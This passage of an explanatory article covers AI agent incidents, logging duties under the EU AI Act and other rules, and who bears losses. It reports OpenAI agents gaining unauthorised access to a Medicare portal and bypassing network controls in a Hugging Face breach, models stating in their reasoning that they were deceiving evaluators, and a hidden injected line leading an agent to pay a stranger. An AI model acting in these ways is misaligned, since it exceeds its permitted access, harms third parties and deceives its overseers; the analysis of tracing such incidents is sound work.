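The other case took much longer. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to an Australian portal for Medicare statistics on 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia). OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on government emails and messages released in November. The company found the incident in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which it began after the July attacks, according to a spokesperson quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

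OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. The email went to a public inbox for security tips, and staff began to deal with it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. On 18 September, they were still checking the agency's own logs to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI had reported.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
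|---|---|---|
| Access | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI linked it to its agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the organisation | 20 July | 10 September |
| Time from access to OpenAI's discovery | About a week | Up to 55 days |
| Time from discovery to notice | Same day | At least 29 days |

In the Medicare case, OpenAI had kept the evidence but didn't recognise the incident for weeks. A hash chain or better log fields would not have made anyone look sooner. Logging had even less to do with the four weeks between discovery and notice, because by then OpenAI knew what had happened.

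A signed agent identifier might have helped Services Australia if its staff had noticed the strange requests and wanted to know whom to call. It would have been less dependable for Hugging Face, because an operator would normally add the identifier as requests leave its network, and the agents in that case had bypassed OpenAI's network controls.

Both cases come from one company's research systems, so the delays aren't typical of commercial assistants. The figures may also be too low, because they include only incidents that somebody eventually traced.

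### Which logging duties apply

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace what the systems did. Article 19 requires providers to keep those logs, generally for at least six months, and authorities can ask to see them.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for many high-risk systems, but the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus law. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that screen job applicants. For AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

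Many agents will fall outside Article 12 even then. Surapani and colleagues explain that working in a listed field doesn't automatically make a system high-risk. The Act exempts some systems that do narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people. An assistant that pays Alice's bills would probably not count as high-risk, while one that decides whether she gets a loan probably would. The Act requires traceability but doesn't prescribe a method, so providers don't have to use hash chains or signed receipts.

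Other rules already apply to agents that handle certain data. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires organisations to document their legal basis for using personal data, give people access to their data and identify breaches. In the United States, HIPAA sets audit requirements for health data. PCI DSS, a security standard that card companies impose by contract, does the same for payment card data. Surapani and colleagues point out that these rules assume one application and one transaction. An organisation could satisfy them by keeping a separate log for each system and still be unable to reconstruct what an agent did across several systems.

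NIST guidance and Singapore's framework for agentic AI also call for traceability, but both are voluntary. For now, operators outside the regulated sectors can mostly decide how much to record.

### Why the model did it, and who pays

A full record would prove that the hidden line was in the model's context when it requested the payment, but not that the line caused the request. The stranger's account number makes it very likely that the line did cause it. If only the amount had been wrong, a misread decimal point would be almost as plausible a cause. If asked for an explanation, the model would generate more text, which may not describe what happened inside it. Reasoning that the model wrote at the time is more useful. OpenAI found that its models often said explicitly in their reasoning that they were trying to deceive the evaluators, but another model might write nothing of the kind.

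A better test is to run the task again. If the operator has kept the exact model version, its settings and the full context, it can repeat the session 100 times with the hidden line and 100 times without it. If the stranger gets paid 80 times with the line and never without it, the line was the cause in any sense that matters to Alice's bank. Surapani and colleagues describe PCAS, a system that records what each step depended on and can rerun selected steps. The test is impossible once the developer retires the model, which may happen before a dispute reaches court.

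Knowing the cause would still not settle who should bear the loss. If nobody can find whoever wrote the hidden line, Alice, the operator, the model's developer and the payments plugin's developer may each argue that another of them should pay. How the $4,800 is divided among them depends on contracts, payment law and the courts. In the Hugging Face case, both companies had agreed by 21 July on whose agents were responsible, but The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* still said the incident was likely to raise questions about liability.
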